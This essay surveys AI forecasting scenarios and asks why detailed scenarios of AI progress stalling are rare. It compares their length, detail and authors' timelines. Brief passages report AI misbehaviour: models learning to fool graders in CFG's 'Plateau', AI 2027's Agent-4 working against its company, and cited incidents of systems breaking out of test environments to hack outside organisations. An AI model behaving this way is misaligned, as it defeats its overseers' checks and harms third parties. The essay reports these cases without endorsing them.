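# Why detailed AI stall scenarios are rarely written

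## What a stall scenario is

An AI stall scenario describes a possible future in which the most capable AI systems barely improve for several years, although nobody has chosen to hold them back. Since the early 2020s, forecasters, think tanks and governments have published scenarios of how AI might develop. The most famous follow the technology, in places month by month, until it outperforms people at everything. Scenarios in which it levels off seem to be scarcer, at least at that level of detail.

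A scenario is a connected account of how a possible future comes about, and its writer need not believe it will happen. The UK government's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* (2023) describes scenarios as a tool for exploring uncertainty, in the hope that policies will work in more than one future. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, normally with a date or a probability, and may come with no story. One example comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes AI forecasts. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarised for the 80,000 Hours podcast, he gave the end of 2028 as his median date for the full automation of AI research, meaning that he thinks an earlier date is as likely as a later one. This forecast doesn't specify who automates what or how anyone responds.

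People in the field use "timelines" to mean the probabilities someone gives for when a milestone will arrive. The milestone is often transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to change civilisation, for instance by doubling the rate of technological progress.

Scenarios also differ in how detailed they are. "AI progress stops before 2030" describes a class of futures that many different sequences of events could produce. A storyline specifies one of those sequences. A detailed scenario adds dated events, quantities, named kinds of actor and the decisions those actors face.

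### Three scenarios from one circle of writers

The oldest of the three is a blog post, *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021). Kokotajlo wrote a history of 2022, then a history of 2023 that assumed the first was true, and continued year by year to 2026. He complained that most stories start from their ending and work backwards, and that serious discussion of AI's future rarely gets as specific as dates and numbers. The post has aged well, though not perfectly. The blogger Scott Alexander, who later wrote with Kokotajlo, described its misses in *Introducing AI 2027* (Alexander, 2025). Kokotajlo had predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but this happened in late 2022. He had also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not appear.

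Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) used the same method on a larger scale in *AI 2027*, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises (role-played rehearsals of events) and comments from more than 100 people. They aimed to predict accurately. In their scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its own research during 2027. They considered that the single most likely year at the time, although their median estimates were later. AI soon surpasses people at every task, and the story then splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending.

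The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", in July 2026. *AI 2040* describes itself as "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing each other. Superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than the best humans at everything while also faster and cheaper, arrives in 2040. It would have arrived in 2030 if the two governments had not intervened.

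All three are reference points for the genre, but Kokotajlo contributed to each of them, so they are not independent samples of what people choose to write about.

### Stalls, slowdowns, pauses and slow adoption

A stall, or plateau, is a period of several years in which the frontier (the most capable AI systems at a given time) barely advances, though nobody has chosen to stop it. A short example appears in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper of the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation. In this example, rapid gains end, and the AI of 2030 is about as capable as the AI of late 2025.

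A slowdown is milder than a stall, because progress continues, though at a clearly lower rate than before. One of the five futures in the UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026), "Slow Burn", is a slowdown in which AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks by 2030. A bad year for AI might be the start of either a stall or a slowdown, but the difference between them grows with time. After eight years, a slowdown to half the old rate has still produced four years' worth of progress, while a stall has produced almost none.

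A pause is a halt or delay that companies or governments choose. TechSpot reported that in August 2026 OpenAI halted reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested safeguards.

Adoption of AI can be slow whether or not frontier models are improving. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, cites early-2024 data in which only 13.5% of EU enterprises used AI, even though models were improving fast. Businesses can also keep finding applications for existing systems during a stall, as in the scenario that Hobbs and colleagues describe. Disappointed corporate customers and booms in AI products are therefore both poor evidence of whether AI has stalled.

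Ordinary usage is looser than this, especially for "slowdown". In July 2026, AI company employees asked Washington to help build a "slowdown plan", as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarized the prescription in *AI 2040* as "slow everything down". Both refer to deliberate choices, which are better described as a "pause".

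The same goes for the "slowdown" ending in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*. A committee of executives and officials votes 6–4 to slow down after signs that OpenBrain's best system, Agent-4, is working against the company. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and trains a more transparent but weaker replacement, which speeds up AI research 20-fold, compared with Agent-4's 70-fold. Even at this slowest point, research runs far faster than humans could manage alone. By February 2028, about four months after the vote, a successor beats top human experts at nearly every cognitive task and speeds up research 200-fold.

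*AI 2040* outwardly comes closer to a stall. Alexander (2026) explains in *Introducing Plan A* that in the mid-2030s the two powers halt at AIs around the level of top human geniuses and plan to spend roughly a decade using them to make stronger systems safe. The frontier stops or nearly stops advancing, but governments hold it there, with inspectors in each other's data centres, and AI meanwhile produces double-digit and even triple-digit annual economic growth.

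Because a pause is chosen, people know why progress stopped and have some idea of how it could resume. In a stall they know neither. Investors, regulators and safety researchers would have to guess whether the next breakthrough was one year away or fifteen, and they would have no treaty from which to learn what others were doing in the meantime. Neither *AI 2027* nor *AI 2040* contains a stall.

### What would have to stop

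A convincing stall scenario has to account for every source of progress at the frontier. The AI Futures Project divides AI progress into more compute (the computing power that developers use to train and run models) and better algorithms, which turn a given amount of compute into more capability. It credits algorithms with about half of current progress. If that is right, and compute stopped growing tomorrow while algorithms improved as before, progress would slow to roughly half its current speed but would not stall. A stall requires both sources to fail, either separately or because the failure of one causes the other to fail. The second possibility is quite realistic, since researchers need compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

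Hobbs and colleagues report that the compute used to train frontier models has more than quadrupled every year since 2010, and that models have become predictably better as they grew. Researchers call these regularities "scaling laws", but they are only trends in past data and could flatten even if spending kept rising. Some experts think current systems work mainly by sophisticated memorisation and interpolation. If so, scaling them up would eventually stop improving them. Others disagree, and there is some evidence that advanced models do carry out key elements of reasoning.

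Algorithms have limits as well. *AI 2027*, the best-known scenario of rapid AI progress, gives an example in which the cost of training a GPT-4-class model halves every year. If AI then made research a hundred times faster, the cost would halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times in total before diminishing returns and physical limits stopped it from falling further. Five halvings would make training 32 times cheaper, and ten would make it about a thousand times cheaper. The scenario's reasoning therefore includes a plateau, although only in algorithmic progress.

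Reliability on long tasks could also stall. The usual measure is the "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a system can complete at a given success rate. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, re-estimated it for 14 models in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). As of February 2026, METR's best performer was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of 14 and a half hours at a 50% success rate but only about one hour at 80%. If the model ran a constant risk of failure for every hour of work, the 80% figure would be a little over four and a half hours, so something besides length must be causing it to fail on some of the shorter tasks. If reliability stalled at this level, companies would have systems that can often do a day's work but still need somebody to check it.

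Investment is the remaining candidate, and it is tied to the others. If compute grows fourfold a year, it is 64 times as large after three years, and cheaper chips offset only part of the added cost. Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a legal-affairs publication, in August 2026 that even if the exponential trends slow down, AI companies could be spending more on data centres by 2028 than the entire US military budget. Investors who doubt the returns could refuse to pay, which might cause the stall they feared.

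One such failure may not be enough to cause a stall, as *What 2026 looks like* illustrates. In Kokotajlo's version of 2024, companies train nothing substantially bigger, and the hype starts to fade. Yet some applications that had failed the year before begin to work, and in 2025 developers get further by letting models run for longer before they answer. One source of progress stops for a while, but others continue. Anyone writing a five-year stall has to explain why those other sources don't keep progress going.

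### Where a stall would begin

A stall freezes AI at whatever level it has reached, so the starting date matters a lot. In 2023 the frontier model was OpenAI's GPT-4, with a time horizon of about four minutes at 50% success. By February 2026 the frontier time horizon was more than 200 times as long. Someone who imagined a stall in 2023 would have pictured a future with clever chatbots that could help with small tasks.

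Even stall scenarios from 2025 start from a low level of AI capability. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a set of five scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, includes one titled "The Plateau". In it, the models of 2026 still make basic reasoning errors, developers run short of data, and American investment stalls.

In August 2026, Kokotajlo told Lawfare that AI was already writing huge amounts of the code at Anthropic and OpenAI. His interviewer cited incidents in July in which systems at the two companies had broken out of their test environments and hacked outside organisations. A stall that began in December 2026 would leave systems at least this capable in circulation. Companies, governments and criminals would then have years to learn how to use them, so the years after a stall need not be quiet. The older scenarios can't simply be reissued with new dates,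 because their opening years don't match what happened.

### The question

Are detailed stall scenarios really rare? If so, why, and do any decisions suffer from the lack of them? Scarcity would not by itself show carelessness or bias, because there can be good reasons not to describe a future. Four possible causes are worth testing: writers may not believe a stall is likely; stories and step-by-step forecasts may suit rapid change better; funders and audiences may reward drama; and planners may sensibly focus on futures in which their work would make more difference.

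## The stall scenarios that exist and how detailed they are

Since 2023 the OECD, the British government, two European institutes and a few forum users have published scenarios in which AI disappoints, slows down or stops improving. So people have thought about a stall, but they may not have worked one out in detail. Several of the scenarios include a good deal of progress despite their gloomy titles.

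### Two scenarios in which the frontier stops

The clearest case is "Progress Stalls", the OECD example from the previous section. Hobbs and colleagues describe the AI of mid-2030 with some care. It answers factual questions well but still makes things up, keeps notes in place of real memories, and loses the thread on long tasks. They also put numbers on it. They took the 50% time horizons of 2025, doubled them, and assumed that growth would then stop. This gives four hours for software engineering, three hours for mathematics and three minutes for operating a computer. The length of software tasks had been doubling every seven months, so the scenario allows about seven months' worth of progress in almost five years. (The frontier was already well past four hours in the month the paper came out.)

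Hobbs and colleagues are much vaguer about how the stall happens. Making models bigger might stop improving them, developers might run out of compute or data, or investors might pull out. Public caution or government policy might also cause the stall, which would make some versions a pause. Alternatively, AI could hit a technical ceiling while investment stays high and society welcomes the technology. "Progress Stalls" is therefore a class of futures rather than a single storyline, and a finance ministry could not use it to learn whether a stall comes with a market crash. The scenario includes no bankruptcies, job losses or new laws, because the paper is about what AI can do and leaves the consequences to others.

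Their historical parallel is the passenger aircraft. Airliners got much faster between 1930 and 1960, but then their speed levelled off at about 500 knots, because drag rises steeply near the speed of sound. It's a good parallel, since air travel kept growing for decades after planes stopped getting faster.

The paper also sketches two variations, each with one ability that keeps improving. In "AI as a Narrow Tool", developers make systems better at mathematics and code, but the gains don't carry over to much else. In "Simple AI Agents", systems get better at checking their own work, so people can trust them with simple errands on a computer. On the OECD's five-point scale, where 5 is human level, each variation raises a single score from 2 to 3.

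The second case is *Preparing for the Age of AI*, an online guide for European decision-makers from Germany's appliedAI Institute, last updated in August 2026. It gives three projections for the next 36 months. In the "Plateau" projection, which the institute gives a 5% chance, AI gets cheaper, faster and somewhat more reliable but only marginally more capable. The guide attributes this to "diminishing returns or unforeseen bottlenecks" but does not specify the bottlenecks.

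The institute says more about consequences, with a short entry for each of ten areas of life. In these entries, companies hire fewer juniors because AI handles routine analysis, and unemployment claims are "elevated but manageable". Start-ups reach $10 million in annual revenue with 20 employees where they once needed 50. Phishing gets more convincing. Large firms benefit while smaller ones struggle to find the expertise. The institute's argument that AI's impact can keep growing after its capabilities plateau seems right, because many of these effects come from businesses catching up with technology that already exists.

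The institute then makes a more doubtful assumption, that the plateau is a floor. It treats the effects listed there as the least anyone should expect, and the matching measures as the least anyone should do. But a stall could cause problems that continued progress would not, such as a collapse in AI investment, so its effects may not simply be a milder version of those of progress. The assumption also shapes the institute's advice. Of its 33 recommended measures, 20 are for every projection, eight are for futures in which progress continues or accelerates, five are for acceleration only, and none is specifically for the plateau.

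### Slowdowns and other near misses

The British government has written three low-progress scenarios, and none of them is a stall. One is "AI Disappoints", from *AI 2030 Scenarios*, a set of five that the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) prepared for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and published in April 2025. In it, developers fail to get rid of factual errors, high-quality data runs short, and by 2030 only organisations that have overcome practical obstacles use even semi-autonomous agents. Capabilities still improve during the decade, but more slowly than people had hoped.

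This is the institutional scenario with the bleakest economics. In 2025, delays to several high-profile systems set off an "AI bust" and a brief financial crisis. Start-ups fail, the big technology firms take over what is left, and investors move on to fusion and quantum computing. Many AI researchers despair because they think they could fix the remaining problems if they had funding. Productivity barely rises and most jobs don't change. Some companies hide the AI in their products in case it hurts sales.

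Its counterpart in the UK government's June 2026 set, "Slow Burn", starts with much more capable AI. Progress slows only after 2028, when developers run into the limits of compute, current model designs and data for specialised work. By 2030 AI writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in cybersecurity. The main narrative covers about two years of slower progress.

A market correction arrives in 2028. Credit tightens, British business investment shrinks and many start-ups collapse, but the large technology companies survive and the United Kingdom avoids a recession. AI companies then put more effort into products and infrastructure, which helps China because it has plentiful energy and factories. Most of the people who lose their jobs are junior staff, and displaced workers often take large pay cuts in their next careers. Populist parties campaign against AI.

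The scoring system for the 2026 set has no score for a stall. Each scenario gets a capability score from 1 to 5, and even a 1 means AI that is "substantially more capable" than the systems of 2026. "Slow Burn" scores 1, as does "Open Frontier", in which an international conflict disrupts supply chains and developers can't get enough compute. A department that tests a policy against all five futures, as the government recommends, will not have tested it against a stall.

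The two British sets also differ on how slow progress would affect safety research. In "AI Disappoints", it gives safety researchers time to make several breakthroughs, but in "Slow Burn", investment cutbacks hold their work back. Either could happen, and which effect is stronger would depend on who pays the researchers and what happens to their employers. A longer scenario would have to specify such details, but a scenario of a page or two can omit them.

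The title "Stalled Progress" is the most misleading of all, because the scenario is mainly about slow adoption of AI. It is one of four scenarios in the World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026), which covers all four in seven pages. In a summary of the report, the World Economic Forum (2026) attributes the scenario's uneven productivity and stagnant economy to workers who lack the right skills and businesses that are slow to adopt AI.

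### The two endings of "Plateau"

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) came closer than any other institution to telling a story about an AI stall. Its "Plateau" scenario in *The future of AI*, the web version of its 2025 scenario set, has dated periods and fictional companies, and each stage causes the next.

In late 2025, developers begin to run out of good data. They turn to training by trial and error, with software grading the results. This works well for narrow tasks, but every subject needs its own grader, and the models often learn to fool the grader instead of learning the task. Meanwhile, a trade war pushes up the cost of American data centres and a recession looms. By late 2026, developers have neither the data nor the money to keep building larger models, and progress has levelled off.

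Companies respond by shrinking existing models to run on phones and laptops. A European company almost catches up with the American and Chinese leaders, and defence analysts stop expecting AI to provide a decisive military edge. Then, in early 2027, the leading company, FrontierAI, makes one last bet on a training run with five times as much compute as any public model has used.

In the first ending, "A bright winter", the bet fails. The new system is only modestly better, and FrontierAI's chief executive makes an offhand remark about an "AI winter", a period when interest and funding dry up. AI stocks plunge, and start-ups fold or become consultancies. But ordinary users hardly suffer. Open-source models keep prices low, doctors learn to cross-check AI diagnoses, and most people have time to adapt. Investors cautiously return in 2028, and by 2029 AI is just another tool.

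In the second ending, "Decentralised mayhem", the bet succeeds, and FrontierAI's system works reliably for much longer stretches. Four months later a rival, OmniAI, offers a similar system with openly available weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. By December 2027 outsiders have removed its safeguards. Criminals use the uncensored versions to hack retailers, logistics networks and local governments. NATO expands its cyber defence centre, the EU creates a cyber police force with emergency powers, and the United States, the EU and China all ban the open publication of large models.

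The best-developed institutional stall scenario has two endings, and the one in which the stall lasts is less detailed. In "Decentralised mayhem", the stall ends within about a year. This ending takes about 760 words, has five dated periods, and contains all the new laws and institutions. "A bright winter", in which the plateau lasts, takes about 380 words, covers more than a year and a half in a single block, and includes no identifiable decision by any government.

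The second ending is worth including because nobody in a stall knows how long it will last, and a government that relaxed too early could be badly unprepared when progress resumed. CFG's policymakers make this mistake when they dismiss FrontierAI's breakthrough as an isolated success. But a lasting plateau poses different problems from a false one, and CFG gave it half as much space.

One of CFG's five takeaways, that "there is no business-as-usual scenario", fits awkwardly with the quiet ending. In context, it means that existing systems are enough to change work and culture, so even a stall would be disruptive. Yet "A bright winter" shows very little disruption outside the stock market. Content creators work with AI instead of losing their jobs to it, large organisations cope with the rise in cybercrime, and society gradually learns to use the technology better. If CFG is right that current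 AI is enough to cause disruption, its plateau ending should have shown some. None of the other four takeaways covers what to do if progress stops. They concern AI that speeds up its own development, safeguards under pressure, concentrated power and the need for resilience.

### Attempts by forum users

*An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* (Yitz, 2025), posted on the forum LessWrong, is a longer story than CFG's. It takes most of its technical assumptions from *AI 2027* but changes the politics. A trade war turns into a global depression. In late 2026 China invades Taiwan, and engineers at TSMC, the world's largest chipmaker, destroy their own factory to keep it out of Chinese hands. America and China rush to build replacements, but even optimists expect this to take more than four years. The American president also limits how many chips the leading AI company can use for itself.

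It is a good account of how a stall might begin, and unlike "Progress Stalls" it has one definite cause. AI is also already advanced when the stall begins. By early 2027 it is slightly better than people at most desktop computer tasks, and China's best model has tripled the speed of AI research. Thousands of copies of that model are only as useful as about ten very fast colleagues, because they all think alike. With no new chips available, progress becomes very slow in late 2027.

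The chip shortage in Yitz's story would hold AI back for about half a decade, but the story covers only roughly the first six months of the resulting stall, in fewer than 450 words. In that time, the economy is recovering, the public blames AI for job losses, and activists hope for a treaty limiting new chip factories, which would turn the stall into a pause. Kokotajlo rightly saw the following years as the main thing missing. He commented that the story "ends too soon" and encouraged Yitz to write the next few years.

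In a comment below the story, another forum user, Vladimir Nesov, suggested that a slowdown depended on whether reliable AI agents arrived by 2027. If they didn't, companies would reach the point where a single training system costs about $100 billion and be unable to justify a bigger one. After that, compute could grow only as fast as chips improved. The slowdown would require only disappointing revenue, not a war or depression. This would make a promising start for a detailed scenario, but Nesov wrote only a paragraph.

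In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Lunt (2025) listed about twenty predictions for the end of 2027. By then, Lunt predicted, people would widely accept that large language models were levelling off, AI companions would be popular, and AI would not have taken many jobs outside a few fields. Lunt, a programmer, argued that these models are good at recall and step-by-step processing but bad at the unconscious connections behind good jokes and scientific breakthroughs. Most of the predictions are about things that will not happen, such as automated research, useful humanoid robots and the theft of models. They still allow for AI that works unsupervised for much longer than in 2025, so Lunt's plateau is only partial.

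This forecast has no narrative, and Lunt seems to have preferred to leave one out. *AI 2027* came with 193 pages of supporting research, which Lunt called "something to apologize for, not brag about". On this view, long chains of reasoning accumulate uncertainty, and a few honest guesses are as good as a detailed narrative. Someone who holds this view has little reason to write a detailed stall scenario, however likely a stall may be.

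### How the scenarios compare

By a rough count, these scenarios are far less detailed than the two long ones by the AI Futures Project. The word counts below are rounded and cover the narrative or predictions, leaving out charts, policy advice and questions for the reader. The figure for *AI 2027* is instead an estimate from the length of the whole document, including notes and appendices. The figure for *AI 2040* is a page count from SmarterX's *The 90-Page Plan to Delay Superintelligent AI Until 2040*. An event counts as dated if the writer ties it to a particular year or a shorter period. A decision counts if an identifiable person, company or government makes it in the story. CFG's row covers the main story and "A bright winter", since the other ending is not a stall.

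| Scenario | Length | Time step | Dated events | Quantities | Decisions shown | Supporting research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, *AI 2027* | 35,000 words with notes | About four months, then monthly in 2027 | At least one in most months of 2027 | More than 30 in the first year | Many, including a 6–4 committee vote | 193 pages |
| AI Futures Project, *AI 2040* | 90 pages | Dated by year | Several, including a deal in 2029 | Many, with economic and compute analysis | Many, including a US–China deal | 17 online supplements |
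| Yitz | 2,300 words | Six months | About ten | About ten | An invasion, an act of sabotage, an executive order | None; borrows from *AI 2027* |
| CFG, "Plateau" | 1,500 words | 8 to 20 months | About six | About five | One company's last big training run | Background evidence and expert feedback for all five scenarios |
| UK government, "Slow Burn" | 1,000 words | One step to 2030, plus an outlook to 2040 | Two | None | None | Evidence annex for all five scenarios |
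| GO-Science, "AI Disappoints" | 950 words | One step to 2030 | Two, both in 2025 | None | None | Advice from over 70 experts on the whole project |
| Lunt | 600 words | One date | None | Two | None | An argument about model design |
| Hobbs and colleagues, "Progress Stalls" | 530 words | One step to 2030 | None | Seven task lengths and nine scores | None | Interviews and annexes for all four scenarios |
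| appliedAI Institute, "Plateau" | 450 words | One step of 36 months | None | A few | None | A study of all three projections |

Length matters less than precision, but the scenarios differ greatly in both. Even if half of *AI 2027* is notes and appendices, the rest is about eight times as long as CFG's "Plateau" with both its endings. For late 2025 alone, *AI 2027* specifies data centres with the equivalent of 2.5 million high-end chips, $100 billion in spending and two gigawatts of power. The two British scenarios in the table contain no figures apart from dates and scores. They include a market correction but don't specify how far prices fall or how much investment disappears.

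Institutions have treated stalls much like their other scenarios, so this brevity is no sign that they dislike them. Hobbs and colleagues gave each of their four scenarios five pages, from "Progress Stalls" to "Progress Accelerates". The UK government used the same headings for its slowdown scenarios as for "Take-Off", its scenario of runaway progress. These bodies typically begin with a few big uncertainties, combine the possible outcomes, and choose a handful of contrasting futures. In 2023 GO-Science started with 32 combinations, cut them to 13, and had experts vote for the final five. A process like this almost guarantees that one scenario will have slow progress and that nobody will spend very long on it.

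The lack of decisions is partly deliberate too. The British scenarios leave out anything the UK government might do, so that officials can try out their own policies. That is sensible for a workshop, but the reader never sees a minister react to the crash, or a company choose between cutting its safety team and cutting its next training run.

The imbalance in detail appears outside these sets. The AI Futures Project worked through one rapid future almost month by month, with years of combined effort and extensive supporting research. No stall scenario here has had anything like that treatment. Institutions, above all public bodies, have named and sketched stalls and slowdowns several times, but nobody has followed a stall through its middle years. Hobbs and colleagues jump straight to 2030, Yitz stops after about six months, and CFG covers about two years, mostly in summary. No scenario yet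 describes the fourth year of a stall, when the data centres are ageing and nobody knows whether to replace them.

There may be exceptions. The UK government encourages its departments to develop the scenarios into narratives for their own policy areas, and some of those could be detailed and unpublished. Work in other languages and reports that banks and consultancies write for clients are also easy to miss. Economists and financial bodies are the most likely to have written a detailed stall scenario, since they routinely model crashes. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) warns that investors could lower their expectations of AI profits, which could cut investment and cause an abrupt market correction. This is not a stall scenario, because profits could disappoint even if AI delivered the expected productivity gains. But anyone who has modelled such a shock over several years has already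 done some of the hardest work of writing a stall scenario.

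## What scenario writers expect, and how likely a stall is

The simplest explanation for why detailed stall scenarios are rare is that the people who write detailed scenarios don't expect a stall. Members of the AI Futures Project, for example, have published many estimates that reflect this view. It is less obvious that low odds are enough to stop someone from writing a stall scenario.

### Who writes the detailed scenarios

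Four people wrote the content of *AI 2027*, according to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page. Kokotajlo had worked on scenario planning as a governance researcher at OpenAI. Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, which campaigns for AI safety, and before that did safety research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Romeo Dean, who forecasts chip production, was finishing a master's degree in computer science at Harvard. Brendan Halstead and the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt joined them for *AI 2040*. Larsen had the final say on its content, according to Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026).

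These are mostly people from AI safety and forecasting. Kokotajlo formed his expectations before he worked for an AI company, so he didn't pick them up from an employer with reasons to believe that its product would soon change the world. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, his 2018 forecasts imply a median of about 2070 for human-level AI. By early 2020 his median was about 2050, and by November 2020 he gave even odds that a "point of no return" would come by 2030. When he joined OpenAI in 2022, his median was already 2029.

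A subtler kind of selection is harder to rule out. People who expect AI to transform the world within a few years have a stronger reason to spend a year describing how than people who expect little to happen. The genre could therefore lean towards rapid progress even if every writer in it were honest and careful.

### The odds they publish

When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median for AI that can do virtually everything people can do was 2028, and Lifland's and Larsen's were both 2031. By November 2025, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2030, Lifland's to 2035 and Larsen's to 2033. Forecasts then moved earlier. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software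 engineering.

A median doesn't show how much probability a forecast gives to late dates, which matters most here. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, goes through Kokotajlo's full distribution for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year is 2028 and the median is 2030, but about 10% of the probability falls after 2050. Ord also divides the distribution by American presidential terms, and 24% of it falls after January 2037. The best-known advocate of short timelines therefore gave almost a one-in-four chance that AI still won't have matched top experts after ten more years.

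Halstead's tail is similar, for an easier milestone. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published its latest forecasts, and its model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%. That leaves a 20% chance that it takes longer than 2035 or never happens. His figures also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so none of the 20% comes from governments stepping in. (The project adopted this assumption explicitly only in August, so Kokotajlo's older tail may include some pauses.)

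The writers mostly say little about what happens in those late futures. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, suggests that AI might get stuck for lack of a proper memory, or that a worldwide shortage of compute around 2028 might slow progress more than he expects. For dates past 2045, he offers only the possibility that he is "fundamentally wrong about everything" and some deference to smart people who disagree with him. Leaving room for that sort of doubt is sensible, but it doesn't give a writer any specific events to describe.

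The forecasting method has the same gap. Its simplest version starts from "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Kokotajlo's median guesses are that uplift is now 2, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That puts the Automated Coder at around May 2028. If present uplift is only 1.04, roughly the lowest figure Kokotajlo considers plausible, the growth takes about 44 months and the date moves to spring 2030.

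Even a very pessimistic starting point delays the forecast by only two years, because the calculation assumes that the doubling continues. The project also tried two other methods, based on time horizons and on company revenue, and found it encouraging that all three gave similar dates. This agreement is some reassurance about the arithmetic but much weaker evidence against a stall, since all three methods extend a rising trend and a stall would make all three wrong. The project's full model does let growth in compute and labour slow down, and both Lifland and Halstead push their personal forecasts later to allow for bottlenecks it leaves out. Lifland worries about data, while Halstead thinks that unreliable reasoning and poor alignment (the problem of getting AI to do what people intend) could become the limiting factor.

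None of this doubt appears in the main premise of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. Its front page states that companies "will probably succeed" at building smarter-than-human AI "within the next 1 to 10 years". The word "probably" leaves room for failure, but all five plans the document compares are responses to AI that is on course for superintelligence.

The project's tabletop exercise excludes an early stall because it opens in the scenario's April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy. The organisers start there because it is the last point in the story that feels to them "anywhere close to a robust prediction". Each run lasts four hours and has eight to fourteen players. The organisers have run the exercise more than 30 times, with participants who included congressional staff, journalists and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic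 and Google DeepMind. Most runs end in superintelligence. In some, China invades Taiwan, and a few escalate to a world war.

An exercise can reasonably start at the interesting part, but its ending is then poor evidence about the odds of a stall, because the players skip the years in which one was most likely to begin. They also rehearse a coup, a theft or a war rather than a funding shortage.

### Why people who expect slower change rarely write scenarios

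The most prominent sceptics of rapid AI change, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, haven't written a stall scenario either. In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect AI to change the world over decades, roughly as electricity did. The *AI 2027* team has pressed them to describe 2035 or 2045 and considers it a deficiency that they don't. In their newsletter of the same name, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that scenario forecasting is "only a meaningful activity within" the *AI 2027* worldview.

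They reason that a technology's effects depend on how millions of people and institutions respond to it, which nobody can deduce from the technology itself. They think nobody can predict the social effects of AI in three to five years, even if capabilities stay where they are. They point out that Kokotajlo's 2021 story was eerily accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about society, as he conceded. They doubt that anyone can see past the world their essay describes, much as someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have thought about factories but not about computers. They also stress that people can choose between very different futures.

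The sceptics themselves distinguish forecasts from scenarios, and I think this argument works better against forecasts. A scenario doesn't have to be predictable to be useful. Narayanan and Kapoor want institutions to become resilient to surprises, and many planners use scenarios for that purpose.

Narayanan and Kapoor's position also gives them little reason to write about a stall. They predict slow effects "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly", so a stall would neither confirm nor refute their view. They found it strange that interest in their essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disputes of this kind are really philosophical disagreements about the history and future of technological change. If that's right, each side would naturally write in the form that suits its philosophy, and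 a view built on historical analogies leads more readily to essays than to dated stories. That last step is an inference, though it fits what Narayanan and Kapoor say about themselves.

The two camps also agree more about the near future than their reputations suggest. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published in Asterisk in November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen agreed that AI would probably match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years. They also agreed that AI might still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029, and that the world in early 2029 would probably look much as it did in 2025. They disagreed about what follows. *AI 2027* predicts that AI will automate AI research and that progress will then accelerate. Narayanan and Kapoor expect real-world feedback to limit the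 pace, and think anything like "strong AGI" is further off than people can reasonably plan for.

Nobody who signed that statement predicted a stall. The sceptical side expects progress on benchmarks to continue and doubts that it matters as much as people think.

Ramez Naam is another sceptic of this type. In his September essay *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) estimated that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects "incredibly rapid AI progress by the standards of nearly any other technology". Noah Smith, the economics blogger who published the essay, added that the AI of 2040 will look godlike whether or not there is an explosion. Naam is a novelist and could surely write a vivid scenario, but he wrote a quantitative argument and asked for better data. He doesn't say why he chose that form, but a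 story wouldn't have answered his question, which was whether a feedback loop is strong enough.

### A late date is not a stall

Forecasters disagree about when AI will become transformative, but those who give later dates aren't necessarily predicting a stall. Ord complains that people use the same words to forecast very different things, and the estimates from 2025 and 2026 support his point.

| Forecaster | What the question measured | Estimate |
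|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, as reported by Forethought | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030; about 10% after 2050 |
| Halstead, for the AI Futures Project | Automated Coder, with no deliberate slowdown | 60% by January 2030; 80% by January 2035 |
| Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen, in Asterisk | AI that can do virtually everything people can | Medians 2030, 2035 and 2033 |
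| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person does | Median 2032 |
| Ord | AI that could take over the world if misaligned and doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away |
| Ege Erdil, co-founder of the research group Epoch AI | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 |
| appliedAI Institute | Only marginal improvement in AI over 36 months | 5% |

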